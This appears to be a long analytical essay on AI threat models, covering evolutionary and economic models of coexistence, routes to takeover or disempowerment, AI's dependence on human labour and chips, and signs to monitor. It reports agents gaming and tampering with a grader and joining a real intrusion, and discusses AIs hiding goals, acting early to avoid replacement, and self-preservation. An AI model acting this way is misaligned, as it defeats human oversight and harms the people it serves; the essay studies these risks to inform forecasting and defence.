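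Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of copies after each failure. As the AI population grows, each copy's share of that human help shrinks, while the lineage's ability to restore itself stays the same. In the example with 95% accuracy, helping stops being worthwhile when *a* reaches about 13%. If *a* starts at 1%, fourteenfold growth in the AI population takes it past that point. Lo and Zhao call this dilution. Dilution ends helping permanently if the AI population can keep growing without people. Otherwise, failures reduce the number of copies, and helping can return.

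People may also stop rewarding the right systems. Checking which AI was helpful takes effort, but everyone benefits from the results, so each person does better by leaving the work to others. In the model, if the benefits are fully shared, people who check have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. If they keep part of the benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. Treating checking as an inherited habit is probably the least realistic part of the model. Societies often pay for shared benefits, such as food inspection, through taxes, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result.

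Harsh punishment isn't a reliable substitute for rewards. In one example, helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15% and escaping inspection reduces it by 20%, while inspectors misjudge 10% of copies. Honest helpers then do best only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of the growth of copies that fail inspection. Openly self-directed copies do best if the penalty is lower, and fakers do best if it is higher, because honest copies still risk being punished by mistake.

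Even if selection favours some helping, it may not favour enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies raise human population growth and self-directed copies lower it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the two effects are equally strong per copy and have no upper limit, at least half the copies must help to keep the human population from eventually shrinking. The highest share of helpful copies in the table, 20%, would be enough only if a helpful copy did at least four times as much good as a self-directed one did harm.

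The model predicts that people will be eliminated when too few AI copies help them and AI can outgrow them without their support. But if AI can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population can restore fewer copies, so each failure does more damage to the AI population. The AI then does less harm, and people recover. AI's full dependence on people can therefore prevent their elimination even when it helps them very little.

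In between, luck can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different random failures. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing. In one run that went well, five early failures held AI back while people became numerous enough to make helping worthwhile, whereas one that went badly had only one early failure.

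Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of values, with AI unable to restore itself. Selection favoured enough helping in only 2.4% of them. A steady bonus of 20% raised this to 36.4%. Nobody knows realistic values for most of the quantities, especially how often a failure would wipe out every copy that nobody restored, so these percentages aren't forecasts.

### A superintelligence that plans ahead

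A superintelligence, unlike an evolving system, would presumably have a plan. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) considers an AI that wants resources people produce, such as zinc, and gives no weight to their welfare. If people would lose less by punishing theft than they would lose to the theft itself, the AI will trade with them. Thompson then assumes the AI is too strong to punish and uses economists' work on predatory rulers and bandits to ask what could still restrain it.

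People may be protected if they can move to another AI that takes less. An AI that seizes everything gains more at first but much less later, because people leave. If it gives enough weight to future gains, it will take only part of what people produce. This protection fails if the AIs collude or if one of them defeats the rest.

An AI without rivals would in effect own everything people make in the future, so it would have a reason to keep them productive. Thompson expects such an AI to tax people rather than ruin them. Suppose it could either seize 100 units now and 10 in each later period, or collect 30 in every period, starting now. If δ is the value today of one unit in the next period, taxing is worth 30/(1 − δ) and seizing is worth 100 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Taxing is better for the AI if δ is above 70/90, or about 0.78.

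Thompson argues that a superintelligence would be patient because it could back itself up and live indefinitely. But patience also depends on how fast the AI could grow its resources by investing them. If they doubled every period, a unit in the next period would be worth only half a unit now. Seizing would then be worth 110 and taxing only 60, even to an AI that expected to live forever.

In the hardest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. The economist Peter Leeson describes a similar arrangement in trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

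The AI might instead force people to work. Thompson treats enslavement as a version of the monopoly case and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and even education if this raised output. Spanish colonists in the Caribbean, who competed for the same indigenous workers, did not behave this way. Thompson's argument works better for a single secure ruler than for several competing ones.

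According to Thompson, people become worse off from case to case as they lose first the power to punish, then the chance to leave and finally the AI's long-term interest in them. The model's payoffs don't support the last step, because an AI that pays in advance pays people as much as it would in ordinary trade. The broader point holds, though. An AI that taxes people who can't leave has subjugated them, even if it never tries to eliminate them.

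### A model in which governance keeps the balance

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, models people and AI as partners under institutions that limit conflict. The main equation is

dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

where:

- *x* lists the condition of each person and AI system, including its resources, trust and social legitimacy, and how far each AI has developed.
- *b* is support from outside.
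- *A* combines everything that holds growth back, including governance and conflict, minus the boost from mutual benefit.
- ν stops growth from running away.

If the restraints are always stronger than the boost, the system settles at the same point wherever it starts. This resembles the Lotka–Volterra condition that each competitor limits itself more than it limits its rival. But Chakraborty calls any resting point a "coexistence equilibrium", so the proof doesn't show that people do well there. Conflict counts as one of the restraints, so it makes the condition easier to meet.

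The simulations are more informative. They use a simpler version of the model with four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Chakraborty ran it from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. About 52.5% of the runs ended in coexistence, 40.5% in domination by AI and 7% in a stagnant state with little benefit. These percentages depend on the range of starting points, so they aren't probabilities. The initial level of AI development affected the outcome most, and high levels usually led to domination by AI.

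Governance helped only in moderation. The standard run scored 0.991 on an index where values near 1 mean that people, AI and institutions are all doing well with little conflict. Without governance, the score fell to 0.320 and AI became dominant. With too much governance, the score was 0.352, and AI did not dominate but developed little and benefited people less.

The strongest influences on the index were how much people gained from AI and how much AI gained from people, followed by conflict from an imbalance between them. Chakraborty assumes that both sides gain, reasoning that AI needs people for data, maintenance, energy and legitimacy. The simulations show what could happen to a partnership that already benefits both sides, but not whether AI will continue to need people.

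### If AI needs nothing from people

All three models of coexistence assume that people have something AI needs. Without it, their predictions change:

| Model | What people provide | Prediction if AI no longer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Lo and Zhao | Restoration after failures | Selection stops favouring help, and people may die out |
| Thompson | Goods that the AI wants | The AI has no reason to tax or trade, and may ignore people or take their resources |
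| Chakraborty | Data, energy, maintenance and legitimacy | The benefit becomes one-sided, which makes domination more likely |

In Thompson's model, even a very patient AI can be better off seizing everything if people's work loses enough value. Suppose a tax brings in only 5 units per period, while the land people live on would still bring in 10 after the AI seized it. Taxing would then be better for the AI only if δ were at least 95/90, which is impossible because δ is always below 1. American farmers likewise planned years ahead, but they still replaced their horses once tractors were cheaper.

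Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI and suggests that people could pay it to limit the harm it causes. But if the AI wants nothing people make, they can offer only what they already own, and an AI too strong to punish could simply take that.

Chakraborty's equations can't fully represent an independent AI. They measure mutual benefit by averaging how well AI meets people's needs and how well people meet AI's. If the AI needs nothing from people, the second value is zero, but the average can still be as high as one half. The equations apply that average to both people and the AI, so the AI still gains from people.

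Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on whether people control AI systems, not on whether those systems need people. Many dogs could survive without their owners but can't breed if their owners keep them apart. Similarly, people could keep deciding which AI systems to copy even if those systems needed nothing else from them, but only as long as people could enforce their decisions.

Lo and Zhao give two reasons to doubt that such control would last. One is that people may come to depend on AI. Staying able to manage without it reduces people's reproduction and helps only when AI fails, so selection favours less independence as failures become rarer. If the reduction were 30% and serious failures happened in 3% of human generations, selection would favour a population in which only 10% of people were independent. This result also depends on treating a social choice as an inherited trait,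 but a company that rarely needs its manual backup has a similar reason to stop paying for it.

The other reason is that good behaviour may not outlast the control that produced it. Suppose people stop restricting AI and restore helpful and self-directed copies equally. If helping reduces a copy's relative reproduction by 5% per cycle and there are 50 cycles in a human generation, the ratio of helpful to self-directed copies will fall to about 8% of its starting value in that time.

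None of these models includes intelligence as a separate quantity. A cognitive advantage affects the results only through what it lets AI do, such as repairing itself, avoiding punishment or replacing human work. An AI far more intelligent than people might still have to keep them alive if it couldn't maintain its own power supply. A less intelligent AI that could maintain and copy itself would have less reason to protect them.

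Losing that protection wouldn't by itself eliminate people. People are eliminated in Lo and Zhao's model partly because it assumes that self-directed AI harms them. Thompson's self-sufficient AI might leave people alone, as hunters do with honeyguides they no longer need. An independent AI would be much more dangerous if it wanted the land and energy people need.

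## What the evidence changes in AI threat models

A *threat model* is a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, including the steps and conditions required. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that greater capability alone is not such an account. A first failure has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and the damage has to be permanent. Each step needs its own evidence, and high scores on cognitive tests are not evidence for all of them. We can't estimate the probability of each step from past contests between species and societies, but those contests show which conditions to look for.

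### Four ways people could lose control

In a sudden takeover, one AI system or many copies of it would hide a goal that conflicted with people's, then act once they could win. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a well-planned coup. The nearest historical case is Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa, when a tiny force seized the centre of a large state by surprise. But the Spaniards then needed forty years and many local allies to control Peru. Encounters between species were slower still, and even the moa lasted about 150 years after people reached New Zealand. A takeover within days or months would have no precedent, so a forecaster who expects one has to rely mainly on arguments about AI itself.

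An AI might act before it was sure of winning. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI that expected its developers to replace it with a newer version could have reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success. If so, people might see failed attempts before a successful one.

AI could also gain control through a human faction, such as a government, company or army, that relied on it to defeat rivals. Similarly, Cortés's indigenous allies helped to defeat one empire and then came under the rule of another. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* that such factions have been limited until now because rulers need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. A faction with automated forces would escape that limit, but it would have no human soldiers to send against the AI. If the AI stayed loyal, a few people would subjugate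 the rest, which could be a catastrophe even though the AI would not be dominant.

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a slower process in which people lose influence without a coup. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because both need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and workers receive about 60% of GDP as pay. If AI did most of the work, businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. People might stay comfortable but lose their say in what the economy produces, or they might eventually struggle to afford necessities.

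American horses lost their economic role in much the same way. Kulveit and colleagues also cite *rentier states*, whose governments live off income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. This comparison is useful because it involves people, but the outcome isn't inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these gradual scenarios leave out opposition. People respond to what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank will fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. Workers could therefore organise against AI before it replaced them, which horses couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and culture. The Mapuche resisted Spain for centuries, but they could feed themselves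 without Spanish help. Workers who depended on an AI-run economy for food would be in a weaker position, so organised opposition is probably more effective early than late.

The fourth threat model is incidental harm, in which AI uses up resources that people need. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a human economy and an AI economy on the same planet could come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. The loss of animal habitat to farms is the closest precedent, because farmers needed nothing from the animals they displaced.

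Markets could cause this harm even if AI systems respected property rights. Suppose a household spends 30% of its income on food and energy, and AI companies outbid people for the land and power needed to produce them. If food and energy prices rise by 8% a year while the household's income stays the same, the same purchases will take up 95% of its income after 15 years. Rising prices would also make landowners richer, so the first people to suffer would be those who owned little and could no longer sell their work.

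The table shows what each threat model needs.

| Condition | Sudden takeover | Takeover through factions | Gradual loss of influence | Incidental harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI competes for people's work or resources | Helps | Helps | Needed (work) | Needed (resources) |
| AI can manage without human labour | Needed for elimination, but not for control | Not needed | Needed in most jobs | Needed for the worst outcomes |
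| AI copies itself quickly or in large numbers | Helps | Helps | Needed | Needed |
| Copies act together | Needed if there are many | Helps | Not needed | Not needed |
| AI has human allies | Helps | Needed | Helps | Helps |
| A hazard harms people but not AI | Helps | Not needed | Not needed | Helps |
| People can't retaliate or withdraw support in time | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Only the last condition is necessary in all four, so it is the most useful one to protect. It also has little to do with how an AI compares with a person on intelligence tests.

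### Overlap with human work

According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to general-purpose AI. Many workers in these jobs may become more productive rather than lose their jobs. AI doing the same work as humans is also different from AI using the same food or land.

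Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' share of US GDP had stayed close to 60% for more than a century. They also reproduce a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them. Similarly, the number of American farm horses was still rising in 1910, before tractors replaced them. Good wages early in automation are therefore weak reassurance.

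*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) suggests a better warning sign, which it calls *breakaway*, the point at which income from automation can fund further automation without savings from workers' wages. Suppose the next stage of automation needs 100 units of extra investment a year and brings in 300 units of extra income for the owners of machines and AI. If the owners save 25% of that income, they can fund only 75 units, but if they save 35%, they can fund 105, and automation can continue even if workers have nothing left to invest. Breakaway therefore depends on how much owners save as well as on technology, so tests of an AI system's abilities would not reveal it.

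### Dependence on people for chips, power and repair

AI still depends heavily on people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when this will end. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems that could keep growing if every human died. It would have to mine materials, make chips, run power plants and repair its own machines. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

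Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about the physical world. Lee argues that robots lack the sensitive hands and durability of a human body, and that a robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth having. He also doubts that AI could easily replace the unwritten knowledge of chip-plant workers. He thinks that if all of them vanished, leaving their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

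Factories worldwide now use more than five million industrial robots (Euronews, *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested*, 2026). Most of these robots do narrow jobs, so humanoid robots are a better guide to how soon machines could replace human workers in general. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a much lower count for the first half of the year than *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), which cites a Chinese industry report. The counts probably differ because the sources define a humanoid robot or a shipment differently.

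The discrepancy matters less than the growth rate. Lee thinks replacing people would take between 100 million and a billion robots. If production doubles annually, the total will reach 100 million in about 11 years starting from 44,000 robots a year, or 10 years starting from 80,000. At 40% annual growth, it will take about 20 or 18 years, respectively. Both calculations assume that the robots never wear out and can do the work, which most of today's robots can't.

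AI might need human physical labor long after it stops needing human expertise. Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee expects this to be possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, though with tens of millions of workers rather than thousands. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says he expects superintelligent AI to build a robot economy before it takes over, and that it might coach unskilled workers by phone in the meantime. Depending on human labor would give an AI a reason to keep people alive, but the AI could either subjugate them or coexist with them.

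Chips are probably the hardest dependence for an AI to end. A few factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and those factories rely on suppliers in several countries. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that South Korean memory makers, for example, need imported machinery and chemicals. An AI that seized a chip factory would still depend on the people who supplied it.

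### Copies that act together

The supply of chips limits the number of AI systems much more than copying time does. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the largest open models, the numbers that store what a model has learned, take up about one terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send that much data in about 13 minutes. Barnett adds that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. If one copy needs eight chips, a cluster of 100,000 could run 12,500 copies.

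Many AI agents can also work at once. Lo and Zhao report that in September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents simultaneously on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Most of the expeditions that set out to conquer the Americas had fewer people than that.

There is some evidence that many agents can also work together against people's wishes. Lo and Zhao describe an OpenAI evaluation in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This is worrying because a shared aim led hundreds of agents to take part in a real intrusion. But that aim centred on a test, which is much narrower than seeking control over people, and investigators found out what the agents had done.

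### Human allies and one-sided hazards

AI has powerful human supporters, though most want profit, convenience or an advantage over rivals rather than AI rule. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restrictions and perhaps to use their own systems for propaganda. One company has apparently already funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Ordinary users may also oppose restrictions on systems that do dangerous work or keep them company. As in Mexico, allies could strengthen a newcomer without sharing its aims or foreseeing the outcome.

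Smallpox helped the Spaniards partly because most of them were immune. A pandemic would give AI a similar advantage, since software can't catch a disease. Bengio and colleagues list the ability to design biological weapons among the capabilities that would make a hostile AI more dangerous. For now, a pandemic that killed most people would also stop the power stations and chip factories that AI needs. AI could fully benefit from a pandemic only if it could manage without the victims, so its immunity would become much more dangerous if Cotra's forecast came true.

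Some hazards would hurt AI more than people. Copies of one model share its flaws, so a single fault could disable all of them. Barnett also cites a report by the research organisation RAND on extreme measures against an AI that had spread across the internet, including shutting down the internet or using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to destroy electronics. Some data centres are shielded against such pulses, but most of the shops and hospitals that people rely on aren't. If a society depended on computers for its food, these measures would be almost as dangerous to it as to the AI.

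### Whether people could still stop it

Governments probably could restrict AI development today if the major powers agreed. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and inspectors could track new chips because so few factories make them. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, thinks this ability is disappearing and sorts the possible losses by how easily governments could reverse them:

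- *Almost impossible*: more efficient training methods, or the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.
- *Difficult*: the spread of untracked chips, training across many small clusters, and society's dependence on AI.
- *Reversible*: the influence of AI companies, weak enforcement, and states' refusal to allow inspections.

More efficient training reduces the number of chips that an uncooperative group would have to hide. The computing power needed for a given capability falls by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a job that took 100,000 chips would need about 11,000 at the slowest rate and fewer than 30 at the fastest. Governments could probably find a cluster of 11,000 chips, but 30 could fit in a small room.

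A government also can't undo the creation of a dangerous model by ordering its developer to delete it, because nobody can yet prove to a rival state that no copy remains. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That precedent is encouraging, but software is much easier to copy than missiles.

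Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. Neither has an agreed measure. A widening gap needn't mean that people have lost control, because they may have started with a comfortable margin. The gap may also be too wide already, even if it isn't growing.

### Where every comparison breaks down

AI differs from every rival species or society in the record, and most of the differences could make it either safer or more dangerous.

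People design, train and select AI systems. Developers can also test the same system in thousands of invented situations, whereas the Aztecs couldn't rehearse Cortés's arrival. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could convince an AI it was about to be replaced and see whether it tried to escape, though they advise extreme care. Such tests fail if the AI recognises them or attacks the test itself, as the 1,200 agents did.

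AI also learns from human culture and can understand human languages and laws, so people can bargain with it far more easily than mammoths could with hunters. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a system that imitates people may pick up their instinct for self-preservation and willingness to deceive. These ordinary human traits could be dangerous in an agent with superhuman abilities.

Conquerors often fought each other, as Cortés and Narváez did. AI copies with the same weights may cooperate more easily, because each can predict fairly well how the others will react. They would still work from different instructions and information, so shared weights don't guarantee a shared goal. Their similarity could also help people, since a method that detects deception in one copy should often work on the rest.

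Natural selection gave every animal in the record traits that helped it survive and reproduce. An AI would not necessarily seek land or offspring, and one without lasting goals might have no use for power. But many goals require resources. Bengio and colleagues also point out that some people might deliberately give an AI a drive to preserve itself, to make it seem more human or because they would welcome AI replacing humanity.

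The speed of improvement is the difference that most clearly disadvantages people. The Mapuche had years to learn how to fight cavalry before Spain sent better weapons. Cortés took two years to capture Tenochtitlan, and even the slowest estimate of progress in AI training implies a ninefold gain in efficiency over that period. People might learn to handle one generation of AI and then face another. However, Bengio and colleagues note that AI can be superhuman at some things and still lacking in others. There may therefore be no single moment when it overtakes people, and its remaining weaknesses could give them more time.

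### How to make a forecast

The argument that greater intelligence leads to dominance is incomplete because it omits the conditions that decided most past contests. The coexistence of most species is also weak reassurance, because most species want different things. It provides little evidence about cases where interests clash, and AI forecasters have to concentrate on those cases.

When interests clashed, empires that needed labour and taxes mostly subjugated the people they defeated, though the Spanish Caribbean was an exception. Farmers who wanted only land displaced or eliminated the animals on it. This pattern suggests that subjugation is the more relevant danger while AI needs people, and that displacement and elimination would become more likely if AI could run its own industry.

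Elimination needs a stronger argument than displacement or subjugation. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many different places and can adapt after a disaster, so even a global collapse might leave survivors. Forecasters should therefore give the three outcomes separate probabilities instead of a single figure for "catastrophe".

Long lists of conditions can also make a catastrophe look too unlikely. Thompson, for example, concludes that the worst outcome requires people to have no sanctions and no exit, and the AI to be short-sighted. Suppose a threat model requires five conditions, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is about 3%. But if the first makes each of the others 80% likely, the chance is about 20%. Self-sufficiency could have this effect, because an AI that could maintain itself could also more easily grow, survive an attack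 and do without allies.

A catastrophe could also happen in more than one way. If four independent kinds of catastrophe each had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 19%. Strict controls on a single powerful system might greatly reduce the risk of sudden takeover but do little about wages or the price of land.

### Signs that would raise or lower concern

Some of the signs below are measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as workers' share of GDP and the amount AI spends without supervision. Others follow from the debate between Cotra and Lee, or from Barnett's list of losses.

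| Threat model | Signs that would raise concern | Signs that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Agents copy themselves to outside servers without permission; break-ins involve more agents and take longer to detect; robots run chip plants or power stations for months without human repairs | Independent testers find less deception as systems become more capable; drills show that operators can shut down every copy of a system quickly |
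| Takeover through factions | Armies or police forces replace people who could refuse orders; a few officials or executives have secret access to the strongest systems; states refuse inspections | Several independent bodies must approve military uses of AI; rival states inspect each other's data centres; outside auditors check whom a system obeys |
| Gradual loss of influence | Workers' share of GDP falls well below 60%; governments collect a shrinking share of tax from wages; AI spends more money without supervision; automation reaches breakaway | More households own a share of AI companies; voters or unions succeed in reversing an unwanted use of AI; public services can still run without AI |
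| Incidental harm | AI uses a fast-growing share of electricity, land or water; food and energy prices rise faster than the median income; courts let AI systems own resources | Prices stay steady as data centres expand; new power stations supply the growth; governments enforce limits on land and water use |

No single figure is conclusive. Workers' share of GDP can fall because of trade or tax changes, for example, and a drought can raise food prices. Several figures moving together would be much stronger evidence, especially if the changes lasted for years.

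Reassuring evidence is also more reliable for some threat models than for others. Millions of workers and employers leave records of what people earn, so a stable wage share is fairly good evidence that people haven't yet lost their economic role. A year without a serious AI incident is much weaker evidence that a sudden takeover is unlikely, because an AI that expected to lose an open conflict would have reason to behave well.
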